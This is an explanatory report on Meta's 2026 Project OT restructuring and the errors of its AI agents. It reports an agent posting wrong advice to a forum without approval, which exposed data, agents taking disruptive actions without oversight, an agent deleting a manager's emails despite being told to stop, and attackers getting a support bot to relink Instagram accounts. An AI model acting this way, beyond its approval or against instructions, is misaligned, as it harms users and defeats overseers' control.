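# AI agents' errors at Meta and the partly cancelled Project OT

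## What was Project OT, and did any team lose 60% of its staff?

Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, was a plan that Meta executives drew up in 2026 to hand much of the company's daily work to AI agents and keep smaller teams of people to supervise them. In the most drastic scenarios, certain teams would have shrunk by as much as 60%, but no known report describes a team that did. Meta, which had about 75,000 employees, laid off about 10% of them on 20 May 2026 and moved nearly as many to new AI teams. By the end of that month, some engineering units were as much as 30% smaller. One newsletter writer who spoke with teams at Meta puts the loss at 30 to 40% in some of them, the highest known figure for an actual cut.

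An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. If a web page loads slowly, a chatbot can explain why, while an agent with access to the company's systems can find the page's code, change it, run the tests and submit the new version, with or without a person checking the steps in between. An executive can therefore imagine an agent taking over part of somebody's job, but that access also lets the agent break things that a chatbot cannot reach.

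### Where the plan came from

Almost everything public about Project OT goes back to one Reuters investigation, Katie Paul's *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), published on 26 August. By Paul's account, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his top lieutenants conceived the plan in January, at their annual leadership retreat at his compound in Hawaii. They wanted Meta to become "AI native". Tina (2026), in *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工* (roughly, "Meta spent a whole year proving that agents cannot replace employees"), relays an internal planning document's definition of the phrase: tools and agents that can interact with one another, automated workflows, and new products built around AI from the start. The definition also included selling AI agents to other companies, a business Meta began to pursue in June.

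Chief data officer Alex Schultz and head of product Naomi Gleit visited Asia in 2025 and, according to three people familiar with the trips, admired how startups there had built their organisation charts around AI. Meta then commissioned its own research into how AI startups organise themselves. Gleit told Reuters in June that she had often worked from Meta's Singapore office, and that some of Meta's teams in California and New York had taken ideas from how people worked there. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, she also said that many of the ideas had come from the bottom up.

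Project OT also had a source within Meta, according to the technology site TechSpot. Ime Archibong, a product executive, started a pilot in 2025 with five small groups, each made up of two or three engineers and a designer working with AI tools. The groups built prototypes in four-week sprints, while Meta's teams normally planned six months at a time. Archibong argued to colleagues that AI tools let a small group move faster, trying out more ideas for less money. By 2026, as Tina describes their thinking, executives were concluding that one capable employee with AI could do what had once taken a larger team, and that Meta therefore had too many employees.

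That step from small teams to smaller teams is the weak point in the reasoning, and Gergely Orosz criticizes it in *The Pulse*, part of his newsletter for software engineers. He grants that engineering teams at startups are getting smaller. But those companies grow more slowly than they once would have and have never carried out a mass layoff, whereas Meta planned to reach the same team size within a year through layoffs and sudden reassignments. A startup that has always had five engineers has no experience of losing nine out of 15 and still having to maintain the systems they looked after. On their trips to Asia, the executives could see what a small team looks like, but not how an old, large team becomes one.

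The plan would shrink teams by offering some employees jobs in new units, laying off others, closing open positions, and pushing out people Meta considered poor performers. This was to happen in two waves, in May and November. One human-resources executive projected layoffs at least as large as the cuts of about 25% that Meta had made three years earlier. On a headcount of 75,000, that is close to 19,000 people.

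The 25% forecast for the whole company is consistent with the 60% figure for the hardest-hit teams if most teams were to shrink by much less, and if many of the people leaving the hardest-hit teams were to take other jobs at Meta. Some of the savings from job cuts were meant for employees who stayed. People familiar with the planning told Reuters that this money would pay for large compensation packages for top AI engineers, and TechSpot reports that the company built a human-resources tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent".

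### What Reuters had, and what Meta confirmed

Paul worked from scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and from conversations with more than 20 people who know Meta from the inside. That sentence on sourcing appears in the long extract in Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart*. It describes the investigation as a whole. The main claims about the plan have different kinds of support:

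| Claim | Basis in Reuters' text |
|---|---|
| Small groups of staff would oversee AI doing much of the daily work of thousands of employees | One internal planning document and three people familiar with the project |
| Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60% | Two of those three people |
| Layoffs would match or exceed the earlier cuts of about 25% | An internal document with one human-resources executive's projection |
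| The restructuring would come in two waves, in May and November | Internal planning documents |
| Meta called off planning for the November wave | One internal document |

Reuters attributed the widely repeated 60% figure to two unnamed people. According to *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary in the English edition of the Cypriot newspaper Politis, Meta acknowledged that the most drastic scenarios involved cutting some teams by up to 60%. The company also confirmed that Project OT existed, and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign team structures and shift staff toward priorities such as producing training data for its AI models.

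Meta disputed how widely the 60% figure applied. It said that the exercise excluded several major units, that the scenarios always included the option of giving people other jobs, and that it never intended to cut 60% of its entire workforce. In its statement, quoted by the magazine Outlook Business, Meta called the project "a scenario planning exercise" that it had asked some teams to conduct. It added that "we didn't move forward with every scenario from the exercise" and that nobody had assumed it would.

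Meta would not name the units for which it had considered a 60% cut, declined to comment on the internal data about its agents' work, and did not make Zuckerberg available. Without the units' names, nobody outside Meta can check how many people each had in April and in June.

Reuters' two sources also spoke of "many teams across Meta", while the company spoke of some teams. Nobody has settled this small difference in wording, and both descriptions could be true of the same list, because "many" is imprecise.

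Readers may disagree about how far to trust the word "exercise", but Project OT was more than a thought experiment, because Meta had set a month for each wave and carried out the first. Reuters' earlier reporting had also proved more accurate than Meta's reply to it. In March, Reuters reported that Meta was planning layoffs that might affect 20% or more of its workforce, and Meta called the report "speculative". In April, Reuters reported that Meta would cut 10% on 20 May and make further cuts later in the year. Meta made the 10% cut on that day, and in August it confirmed that it had planned two waves.

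The reporting does support Meta on the narrower point, however, because no one has shown that it decided to cut a named team by 60%. The Next Web reports that leaders cancelled the second wave before working out how many people would lose their jobs. Outlook Business reports that the 60% in Meta's scenarios was spread across both waves. A team facing the full 60% cut would therefore have reached it only after November, in the second wave, which Meta never finished planning.

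### What Meta did in May

Zuckerberg called off planning for the second wave on the night of 19 May, hours before the first wave of layoffs began the next morning. An internal memo from April had put those layoffs at about 10% of the workforce, or roughly 8,000 people, and Meta's spokesperson Erica Sackin confirmed to the American broadcaster NPR that day that the company had notified those employees. The figure for transfers has weaker support. NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) attributes it to a person not authorised to speak publicly, who said that Meta was moving 7,000 people to teams that work on AI projects. Reuters had seen an internal memo about four new teams that would build AI tools and apps. Sackin would not say which teams were growing or shrinking. Meta's August statement mentioned only "thousands" of employees who had moved to "several newly-established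 teams", which is consistent with 7,000.

The layoffs and transfers removed about 15,000 people from their teams. Meta's second-quarter filing listed 75,472 employees at the end of June, including roughly 8,000 who were leaving. If Meta had spread the losses evenly, each team would have lost about 20% of its staff, a third of the 60% in question.

Meta did not spread the staff losses evenly. Some of the engineers moved to a new unit called Applied AI Engineering, where they wrote software-engineering problems used to train AI models. Meta said that data from the unit had helped to train a model it released in July. In internal posts, many of the engineers called the work rote. The unit also had very few managers. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Made 'Mistakes' in AI Workforce Shift*, a June Reuters report by Paul and Babu, gives a ratio of up to 50 staff per manager. Each transfer left the engineer's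 old team one person short, much as a layoff would, but it was not a job loss because the engineer still worked at Meta. Much of the confusion about Project OT comes from adding transfers and layoffs together without saying so.

TechSpot reports that transfers and layoffs had together cut headcount by as much as 30% in the hardest-hit engineering units by the end of May. Meta later let some of the engineers return, so the figure applies only to that point in time.

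Orosz reports higher losses, writing that some teams had cuts of 30 to 40% and struggled to cope with their workloads. He also talked with teams from which Meta had reassigned key engineers who knew things nobody else did. This is his own reporting and does not come from Reuters. He does not say how many teams he means or how he measured the loss, so it would be a mistake to treat the range as a statistic. The range does agree with his other figures, which are that Meta laid off about 10% of its engineers and that infrastructure and product teams lost a further 20 to 30% to AI training work, for a total of 30 to 40%.

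His range is also consistent with the lower figure. TechSpot's 30% is for units, which contain many teams, so when a unit shrinks by 30%, some of its teams will usually lose more than that and others less.

Orosz's article also uses the same range with a different meaning. He suspects that Meta had planned to lay off 30 to 40% of its entire workforce. He marks this as a guess, and it goes well beyond the human-resources projection that Reuters found.

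On a team of 15 engineers, a 10% cut removes one or two people, and the rest can probably take over their work. A 30% cut removes four or five. By Orosz's figures, only one or two of them would have lost their jobs, and the others would be writing training problems elsewhere in the company. A 60% cut removes nine and leaves six.

Orosz says a healthy on-call rota, the schedule that determines who responds when a system fails at night or at the weekend, needs at least six people. A team of 15 that lost 60% of its staff, as in the drastic scenario, would have had exactly six, so it would have fallen short whenever someone fell ill, went on holiday or resigned. If it had lost 40%, the top of Orosz's range, it would still have had nine.

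In a company of Meta's size, a single team could still have lost 60% of its staff. A group of five would have shrunk by that much if it lost one member to the layoffs and two to transfers, and no published figure rules this out. But that would be chance in a small team, whereas in the scenario Meta deliberately shrank a team and gave the missing people's work to agents. No source describes a team that went through that, and Orosz, who gives the highest figures for the real cuts, states outright that the 60% cuts did not happen. Meta's move to pods, small teams of three to five people which at least 11 units had adopted by June, is not evidence of such cuts either, because a unit can divide 15 people into four pods and keep all of them.

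### How the scenario turned into an event

Many readers will have seen a different version of this story. Reuters' report moves quickly between what executives explored and what Meta did, and the difference is easy to lose in a summary of one or two sentences. Slashdot preserved it by writing that Meta "explored" shrinking some teams, but other summaries left out "explored" or "some".

The crudest version of the claim applies the 60% to all of Meta. It appears in the headline of the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), or "Zuckerberg wanted to cut 60% of Meta's workers and replace them with AI". Sixty per cent of Meta would have been about 45,000 people, more than five times the number who lost their jobs in May. The article itself reports Meta's denial and explains that the figure concerned particular units and included transfers.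 The headline on the Israeli site ynet is closer to the facts. In *צוקרברג תכנן לפטר 60% מהעובדים בצוותי מטא*, Wullman (2026) writes that Zuckerberg planned to fire 60% of the employees in Meta's teams but retreated at the last moment. The headline is right about the retreat, but "fire" leaves out the people who would have moved to other jobs, and the wording doesn't make clear that the figure was for certain teams only.

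A more consequential mistake is to think that Meta carried out the 60% cut and that it then failed. Tina introduces the scenario of a 60% reduction, then lists "as a result" an explosion in the volume of code, destructive actions by AI, more incidents and longer hours of firefighting for the remaining staff. This order suggests that Meta replaced most of a team with agents and that these problems followed. But the internal post about agents taking disruptive actions is from April, a month before the first wave of layoffs, so those agents were working in teams that had not yet been through the layoffs. Further down, Tina's article gives the correct figure of 10% for the cut in May.

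The German writer Cornelißen (2026) opens *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* by saying nobody is surprised that companies cannot shrink product teams by 60% by placing agents next to them. That prediction may well be right, but Meta's experience cannot confirm it because Meta did not try such a cut. In France, the teaser for *Project OT* (Bada, 2026) begins with "Des équipes réduites jusqu'à 60 %" ("teams reduced by up to 60%"), and a reader who stops there will take the reduction as a fact. Meta implemented the first wave of the plan and abandoned the second before implementing it, so the summary line of *Mark Zuckerberg Had a Secret Plan to Replace Meta Staff With AI* (Tangermann, 2026) is half right in describing the plan as crumbling "under implementation".

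Even careful summaries made the 60% figure sound slightly firmer than it was. TechSpot writes that internal planning "called for" cuts of up to 60%, which turns something executives had explored into an instruction. Politis attributes the figure to internal planning documents, but Reuters got it from two people. The second error matters little because Meta confirmed the figure.

A few retellings went wrong in the other direction. AInauten's *Mark Zuckerberg Had a Secret Plan to Replace Meta Staff With AI*, a digest of Tangermann's Futurism article, says Meta has never confirmed the plan, although Meta had confirmed it to Reuters before the story ran. InternetUA's *Цукерберг мав таємний план замінити працівників штучним інтелектом* (2026), taken from the Ukrainian news site TSN and published a day after InternetUA's first article, says the company later recognised the 60% figure as unrealistic.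 Meta's statement contains no such admission, and Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed course.

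## Which tasks did Meta give to AI agents?

By September 2026, AI agents at Meta were writing code, helping to run the company's internal systems, answering specialist questions and helping users with their accounts. Meta also planned to let agents help set the daily priorities of small teams. In a lawsuit, 26 employees allege that AI systems chose whom to lay off, which Meta denies.

| Task | Did agents do it? | What a person had to approve |
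|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Yes | Normally each finished change, though engineers describe exceptions |
| Changing and running internal infrastructure | Yes | Unknown; some agents acted without enough oversight |
| Answering technical questions | Yes | Apparently no single answer; experts corrected mistakes afterwards |
| Customer support | Yes | Apparently nothing, even for a change of email address |
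| Setting a team's daily priorities | Planned | Unknown |
| Choosing whom to lay off | Alleged | Everything, according to Meta |

In an internal memo in April, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, envisaged agents that "primarily do the work" while employees instruct them, check the results and help them improve, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta was then introducing the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded US employees' clicks and keystrokes as training data for agents. The memo is better evidence of Meta's aim than of its practice in April, because a company that still has to collect examples of how people click through menus does not yet have agents that can do most office work.

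### Writing code

The evidence is strongest for code. Zigler's *How Meta built the agentic infrastructure* says that agents on DevMate, an in-house platform for Meta's engineers, eventually submitted 50% of all code changes at the company. The article, published on a software vendor's blog, is about James Everingham, who ran the organisation that builds tools for Meta's engineers. He now heads guild.ai, an AI company, and has a commercial reason to present DevMate as a success.

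Meta's targets are better documented. Business Insider obtained an internal document that listed them, and The Week (2026) and Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* relay its findings:

- In the creation organisation, which builds tools for making content, 65% of engineers were to write more than 75% of their committed code with AI in the first half of 2026. Committed code is code that an engineer has saved to a project's tracked history.
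- The Scalable Machine Learning organisation, which works on AI models and infrastructure, aimed for 50 to 80% AI-assisted code in February 2026. A senior engineering manager there added, "We are not tracking this via metrics."
- Across the central product organisations, 55% of engineers' code changes were to be "Agent-Assisted".
- For the last quarter of 2025, Meta wanted 80% of mid-level to senior engineers to adopt AI tools such as DevMate, Google's Gemini or Metamate, Meta's internal assistant.

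Only the 55% target is explicitly about agents. Engineers can write code with AI without handing it a task, for example by accepting its suggestion for the next line. The first target set 75% as the minimum share of code that each engineer had to write with AI to count towards the goal, although People Matters describes it as some teams generating "as much as 75%" of their code with AI. If 65% of engineers had written exactly 75% of their code with AI, the other 35% had used no AI, and everyone had written the same amount, AI would have helped with about 49% of the organisation's code.

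A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that the company's performance programme focused more on the impact of using AI tools than on use alone. Meta also wanted its engineers to use its own agents so that it could improve its models' coding ability. Mann reports in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* that Maher Saba, the vice president in charge of Applied AI Engineering, asked engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode, an in-house coding agent.

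Teams at Meta differed in who approved the agents' code. *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small team used an agent to build Forum, a standalone app for Facebook groups. An engineer signed off on everything the team shipped. *Slow down to speed up* (The Pixel Pioneers, 2026), a June blog post that appears to reproduce an issue of Gergely Orosz's newsletter, describes less human review elsewhere at Meta. Meta engineers told its author about changes that AI had both written and reviewed, and the post says that more changes were going live without any human review.

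### Running systems and answering questions

Meta gave AI agents the tasks of writing changes to programs and operating programs that were already running. According to the description of a July conference talk, published by @Scale (2026), Meta's conference series for engineers, the company's goal is to use agents "to build new systems and operate existing ones". Teams were using AI to diagnose failures in GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and to repair outages.

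An agent that repairs outages needs permission to restart servers or change settings, for example, and the same permissions let it cause an outage. The speakers planned to cover guardrails against "destructive actions", so Meta's engineers were aware of this danger by July. Three months earlier, according to an internal post reported by TechSpot, agents without sufficient oversight had been taking disruptive actions on a large scale. At least some agents were therefore changing systems without a person checking each step. It is not publicly known which actions needed an engineer's approval.

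Answering questions looks safer, because the agent produces only text. On its engineering blog, Meta (2026) describes an agent that serves as a second expert in a specialised field. Its designers store its knowledge as text that people can inspect, and keep this separate from the instructions for how it should reason. If an engineer asks why a service rejects a certain type of file and the agent gives an outdated reason, a specialist corrects the answer. The system turns the correction into an update to the stored text and runs regression tests, which check that previously correct answers are still correct. The next engineer to ask should then get the new answer, without anyone having to retrain the underlying model.

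So the human expert's main job is to correct the agent, and a wrong answer can reach an engineer before any expert sees it. A wrong answer does harm only when somebody acts on it, and engineers ask such questions in order to act on the answers. The arrangement also depends on experts being available to correct the agent. Meta presents the agent as a way to preserve specialist knowledge, yet in the spring it had moved engineers with rare knowledge out of the teams that relied on them.

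### Customer support

The customer support bot served the public. It met the working definition of an agent because it could change an account as well as explain how accounts work. It could replace the email address attached to an Instagram account, which is a powerful permission because whoever controls the address can usually reset the password.

Gergely Orosz writes that hackers took over accounts in June just by asking the bot to change the address on them. It seems that no employee had to approve the change. There is no sign that the bot was part of Project OT or that it replaced a particular support team. The incident shows that Meta was willing to let an agent change account addresses, but not that an agent replaced anyone.

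### Pods and the AI-Native Playbook

Meta designed pods as teams that would work with agents every day. They grew out of Ime Archibong's 2025 pilot with five small groups. The groups worked in four-week sprints, and Archibong compared these to the fast break in basketball, which gives a team more and better shots. Traditional teams at Meta planned half a year at a time, long enough for a group to finish about six sprints.

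The five groups in this small pilot had 15 to 20 people in total, as many as a single large product team. They made prototypes, which can be thrown away if they fail, whereas a feature that people use needs years of maintenance. The pilot could therefore show that a few people with AI tools try out ideas quickly, but not that they can look after an existing product.

Meta extended the pod model anyway. Arise TV's *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave* reports that by October, an internal post called the AI-Native Playbook was encouraging other teams to adopt it. The article draws on Reuters' August 2026 investigation, so it must mean October 2025, three months before the Hawaii retreat. Pods therefore predate Project OT, and Meta's executives already had a design for small teams when they began to explore how many people they could do without.

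Under the Playbook, a pod of three to five people replaces a product team of 10 to 20 specialists. Engineers, designers and product managers all become "builders", and layers of middle management disappear. If one pod took over all of a team's work, the number of people would fall by between 50% (from ten to five) and 85% (from 20 to three). Orosz connects an internal slide with the same team sizes to the 60% scenarios.

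The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity* cites a Business Insider report on an early trial in which about 1,000 people who worked on developer tools in Reality Labs, Meta's division for headsets and smart glasses, would become "AI Builders", "AI Pod Leads" or "AI Org Leads". Engineers might take on design work, for example.

Management also changed, under what an internal announcement called a "village approach". The head of a unit would oversee 30 to 50 people, or between six and 16 pods. Each pod had a lead who ran the daily work but had no formal authority as a manager. Only the unit head could rate builders' work, although the lead saw it every day. One employee assigned to lead a pod complained of getting neither manager training nor access to "ratings & manager tools".

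Human-resources staff and what The Next Web describes as unspecified "AI systems" would help unit heads with this. Meta declined to explain the phrase, but said that people, not AI, had always decided performance ratings and promotions.

The Playbook also provided for "agent-assisted analysis" to set a pod's priorities each day. This might mean that an agent reads overnight error reports and suggests which fault to fix first, or that it ranks everything on the pod's list. It is also unclear whether a builder could overrule the agent. Lenny's Newsletter, whose writer spent time at Meta, describes the closest known practice. An agent at Meta reads the code overnight and tells leaders what teams have actually shipped, and executives run their reviews from a document that an agent wrote. Such an agent reports on finished work, and there is no evidence that Meta's agents also decided what people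 should do next.

At least 11 units, including engineering and research teams, had reorganized into pods by June 2026. That count does not measure how much work their agents did.

### One feature in a traditional team and in a pod

If Meta wants to let members of a Facebook group search old discussions by date, a product manager in a traditional team writes the requirements and a designer draws the screens. One engineer writes the iPhone version, another the Android version, and a third the server code. Colleagues review the code before it goes live. The product manager then reports progress up the management chain in slides. AI may help with any step, for instance by completing a function, but a person carries out each one, and the next specialist often has to wait for them to finish.

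In a pod, a builder starts with a paragraph and a rough working prototype, which Lenny's Newsletter says have replaced the long requirements document at Meta. The remaining steps can follow the method that Guo and colleagues describe for Forum:

1. The builder turns the idea into a precise specification. An engineer would guess what the app should show if nobody posted on the chosen date, but an agent may fail unless somebody has told it.
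2. The agent plans the work, writes the code, builds the app and runs the tests. If a test fails, it corrects the code and tries again.
3. Other agents open the app, tap the search button as a user would, read the screen and report anything that has stopped working.
4. The builder receives the finished change with the test results and a recording of the trial run, and decides whether to approve it.

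In this arrangement, which Guo and colleagues call "human-on-the-loop", the engineer sets the goal, watches the run and steps in if the agent drifts. They present it as a target the team had only partly reached. Some stages ran on their own by October 2026, while others still had an engineer in every round.

The pod saves time because several agents can work at once while the builder does something else, but fewer people look at the feature before it goes live. In the traditional team, a designer or a second engineer might notice that the search also shows posts from a period when the group was private. In the pod, the builder has to notice it, unless someone has written a test that catches it. Guo and colleagues similarly write that how much work they can safely hand to agents depends on how far they can trust the automatic checks. Without good checks, they warn, engineers merely go from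 writing code to reviewing code that looks finished but isn't.

### Choosing whom to lay off

In the lawsuit over the May layoffs, which the plaintiffs filed on 13 July 2026 without giving their names, the claim is that AI was involved in a decision that managers usually make. According to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026), they allege that Meta used "a constellation of internal artificial-intelligence systems" to score, rank and select people. A Reuters analysis carried by Euronext gives more detail on some of the systems. The plaintiffs name:

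- Metamate, an assistant built on a large language model;
- a "second brain" that employees trained and that tracked their communications and documents;
- a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history;
- dashboards that counted how many tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, each employee used, and that sorted people into groups such as "AI Native" and "AI Enabled";
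- software that helped to rank employees' performance.

Their legal complaint is that such scores put people who have taken leave at a disadvantage. Somebody on parental leave for three months types nothing and uses no tokens, so a score that counts activity will fall however good that person's work is. Fortune (2026) reports the allegation that Meta did not account for protected leave and did not pause for the individual reviews that the law requires. All 26 plaintiffs had taken protected leave and had requested or received an accommodation for a disability. That alone does not show that Meta chose such people more often, because people with the same grievance may have come together to sue. Testing the claim would require comparing the share of employees with recent leave among the 8,000 laid off with the share in the whole workforce.

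Most of the systems on the list are not clearly agents. A dashboard that counts tokens is a measuring tool, and even Metamate may have only answered a manager's questions. Proving that Meta used all these systems would not show that an agent chose anybody. There is also no evidence that the plaintiffs' "second brain" is the agent for specialist questions described on Meta's engineering blog, although Meta has used the same phrase for that agent.

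Meta responds that humans made all the decisions about the layoffs. That claim depends largely on what counts as making a decision. A manager who approves a list in the order that software ranked it has formally made a decision, but the ranking may have determined the result. The manager's role is greater if they know the people and ignore the ranking. Only evidence of what information the managers had can settle the dispute, and Meta holds that evidence.

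The plaintiffs asked for a temporary restraining order to stop Meta from ending their employment from 22 July, but Judge William Orrick refused on 17 July. Black (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Novel Suit for Allegedly Using AI Systems to Fire Workers* that Orrick found too little evidence that Meta had used AI in the layoffs, because the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened". The law firm Manatt notes in *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* that the court left open a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order, if the plaintiffs could present evidence about Meta's criteria and systems. The merits were still undecided when Carlton Fields, another law firm, summarised the case, so the court had not ruled on whether AI helped to choose the people Meta laid off.

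### Whose work did the agents take over?

The Reuters article *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* names no team whose work Meta gave to agents, and Meta has not named one either. The agents whose tasks are known either worked alongside employees or, like the support bot, did a job that no source links to a particular team. Forum, the most detailed public example of a small team working with an agent, was a new app, so it had no earlier team for the agent to replace.

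## What did the agents do wrong?

The publicly known failures from the spring of 2026 involved three of the jobs Meta had given AI agents. In March, an agent posted wrong technical advice on an internal forum, and an employee who followed it exposed sensitive data to colleagues not authorized to see it. In April, according to an internal post, agents were taking disruptive actions on a large scale. From mid-April to the end of May, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support bot to help them reset the passwords.

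The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* describes another case, from February, in which an agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, against her instructions and continued after she told it to stop. Yue had set the agent to work on her own inbox, so it was not doing a job that Meta had taken from someone else.

### The wrong answer on the forum

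An employee posted a technical question on an internal discussion forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. Jyoti Mann, who broke the story in The Information after seeing internal messages and an incident report, wrote that the agent finished the analysis and then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong. An employee acted on it, and for almost two hours people at Meta could open company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta classed the incident as Sev 1, the second-highest level on its internal scale.

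The agent should have shown its answer only to the engineer who asked for it, according to *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the AI Incident Database's copy of a report by the technology site The Verge. So the agent made two separate mistakes by getting the answer wrong and publishing it.

Nobody has published the question or the advice, but an invented example shows how written advice alone can expose data. Suppose a program fails because it doesn't have permission to read a table of customer records. A good answer would be to give that program permission, while a bad one would be to open the table to everyone in the company. Either would get the program working again, so an employee who followed the bad advice would have no obvious reason to look further. The exposure would go unnoticed until somebody checked who else could read the table.

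Meta said that people had made the decisive mistake. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent had only replied to a question, and that a human could have posted the same bad advice. A disclaimer in the footer labelled the reply as a bot's, and Clayton said the employee's response in the thread showed that they knew this. Clayton also said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or made other checks.

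This seems right, since no account describes the agent changing a setting or opening a file. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, drew a similar conclusion in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. He said that the agent could cause a breach without privileged access because it only needed a human to trust its output. Kairinos sells protection against such risks, but his description matches Meta's own.

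Clayton's argument is weaker as an excuse. Readers could learn from the disclaimer that a bot had written the answer, but not whether the answer was correct. The employee knew it came from a bot and followed it anyway, which is some evidence that a label does not protect people from bad advice. The Verge also objected that a human expert might have tested the solution or thought it through more fully before sharing it.

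The agent had also removed one of the checks that Clayton wanted people to make. If it had waited for approval, the engineer who asked for the analysis could have read the answer first. They might have spotted the mistake, or they might have pasted the text into the forum unread, with the same result. It is unclear whether the engineer meant to post the answer publicly.

Accounts of the incident differ on several details. The Verge and The Decoder reported that the exposure lasted just under two hours, while ITPro reported more than two. The Decoder says that "a second employee" followed the advice, but does not make clear whether this was the person who had asked the question. ITPro's wording suggests that it was, and Clayton's remark about a reply in the thread is consistent with this. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 18 March 2026, but The Information and The Verge both wrote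 that it had happened the week before their reports, so 18 March is probably closer to the date of the coverage.

A more important difference is in how the accounts describe what the agent did. Mann's opening sentence has the agent "taking action without approval that led to the exposure", which could suggest that it opened the data itself, but Mann later describes the action as a forum post. Meta and The Information therefore agree on the events and differ mainly in emphasis. The word "rogue", which appears in the headlines of The Information, The Verge and The Decoder, fits the unapproved post but not the wrong advice, which caused most of the harm.

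It is hard to judge how much harm the incident caused. Meta confirmed it and said that "no user data was mishandled". According to The Decoder, the company also said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made data public. Both statements are about what people did with the data, so they don't rule out that an employee saw something they should not have seen. Meta has not published how many people had access or to how many records. ITPro writes of "huge amounts" of data but gives no figure.

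Clayton described the agent as similar to OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that act on a user's behalf, and said it ran in a secure development environment. Such an environment can limit what an agent does to other systems, but it gave no protection here because the agent could post to a forum and a person outside the environment could act on what it wrote. There is no sign that this was the agent for specialist questions described on Meta's engineering blog.

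### The infrastructure teams' warnings

In March, Meta's infrastructure teams, which keep the company's servers and internal software running, raised concerns about problems related to the growing amount of AI-generated code, according to posts that Reuters obtained for its August investigation. TechSpot reports that one post described "reliability warning signs". In April, another post said that AI agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

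The published accounts do not identify those actions. Neither TechSpot nor The Next Web names a system that failed, a task the agents had, or a person who let them run unsupervised. The number of agents involved is also unknown, as is whether any Facebook or Instagram user noticed. The only thing known about the human role is that there was too little oversight. Neither account includes a reply from Meta to the posts.

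The wording has at least two interpretations. One is that humans may be unlikely to take such actions because they work too slowly. For example, an engineer and an agent might both need to free up storage space and wrongly believe that nobody needs files untouched for 90 days. The engineer might delete them on three servers and stop when a colleague complains, but the agent could delete them on 10,000 servers before the first complaint. On this reading, the agent's judgement is no worse than the engineer's, but its mistake spreads further.

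The other possibility is that humans have better judgment. An engineer can write a short program that deletes files on 10,000 servers as fast as an agent can, but most would hesitate to run it without asking somebody, because they know what it might break and who would be angry. An agent may lack that knowledge or fail to apply it.

If the problem was speed, Meta could prevent most of the damage by limiting how many servers an agent may change at once. If it was judgement, a limit would only make each mistake smaller, and somebody would still have to approve the risky steps. The nine quoted words are not enough to tell which it was, and it may have been both.

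Other companies have had similar failures. According to The Decoder, code changes by agents contributed to a 13-hour outage of a tool at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. That makes the April post more believable, but it doesn't show what went wrong at Meta.

The March post is weaker evidence of an agent's error because it described a warning sign rather than a failure, and the concern was about AI-generated code in general, not only code from agents. Faulty code can sit in a system for weeks until an unusual input triggers it, while an agent that restarts the wrong servers causes trouble at once.

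No source connects the March warning with the wrong answer on the forum, though both date from the same month. The warning was about reliability, meaning whether systems keep running. The forum incident was a failure of confidentiality, in which the systems kept running but gave people access they should not have had.

The April post is good evidence that the engineers who had to repair the agents' damage considered it serious, but the few words quoted from it are not enough to reconstruct a single case. The infrastructure engineers who wrote it were addressing colleagues, months before the press reported on any of this, and such engineers are among the first to notice when something breaks. They also have to clean up after other teams' changes, which gives them a reason to stress the dangers of changing things quickly. Major incidents at Meta rose by 40% over the year, but that total includes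 incidents with other causes.

### How attackers took over Instagram accounts

The Instagram takeovers are much better documented, because attackers published their method and US states require companies to report such breaches.

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that the assistant could reset passwords and do other account maintenance, and that Meta advertised it with the slogan "Solutions, not just suggestions". The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta had designed the assistant to replace human support staff in routine account recovery.

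Many users probably had little human help for the agents to replace. Krebs on Security (2026), a journalist's site about computer crime, quotes a security blog on how recovering a valuable account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Meta says its support agents increased the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered a hacked account by 30% in 2025. That was before the extension to all accounts.

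#### The attack

Krebs on Security describes a video that pro-Iran hackers released on Telegram, a messaging service. The attacker first made their internet connection appear to come from the area where the account's owner lived. They then asked for a password reset, chose to chat with the support assistant, and told it to link the account to their own email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let the attacker set a new password.

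Entering a one-time code is reasonable evidence that someone owns an Instagram account if the code was sent to the email address already on file, because it shows that they can read the owner's email. In this case the attacker had supplied the address, so entering the code showed only that the attacker could read their own email.

Meta explained in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, that the system did not properly verify whether the address in the request matched the one on the account. The system should have rejected an unfamiliar address but instead sent the reset link to it, apparently without any employee's approval.

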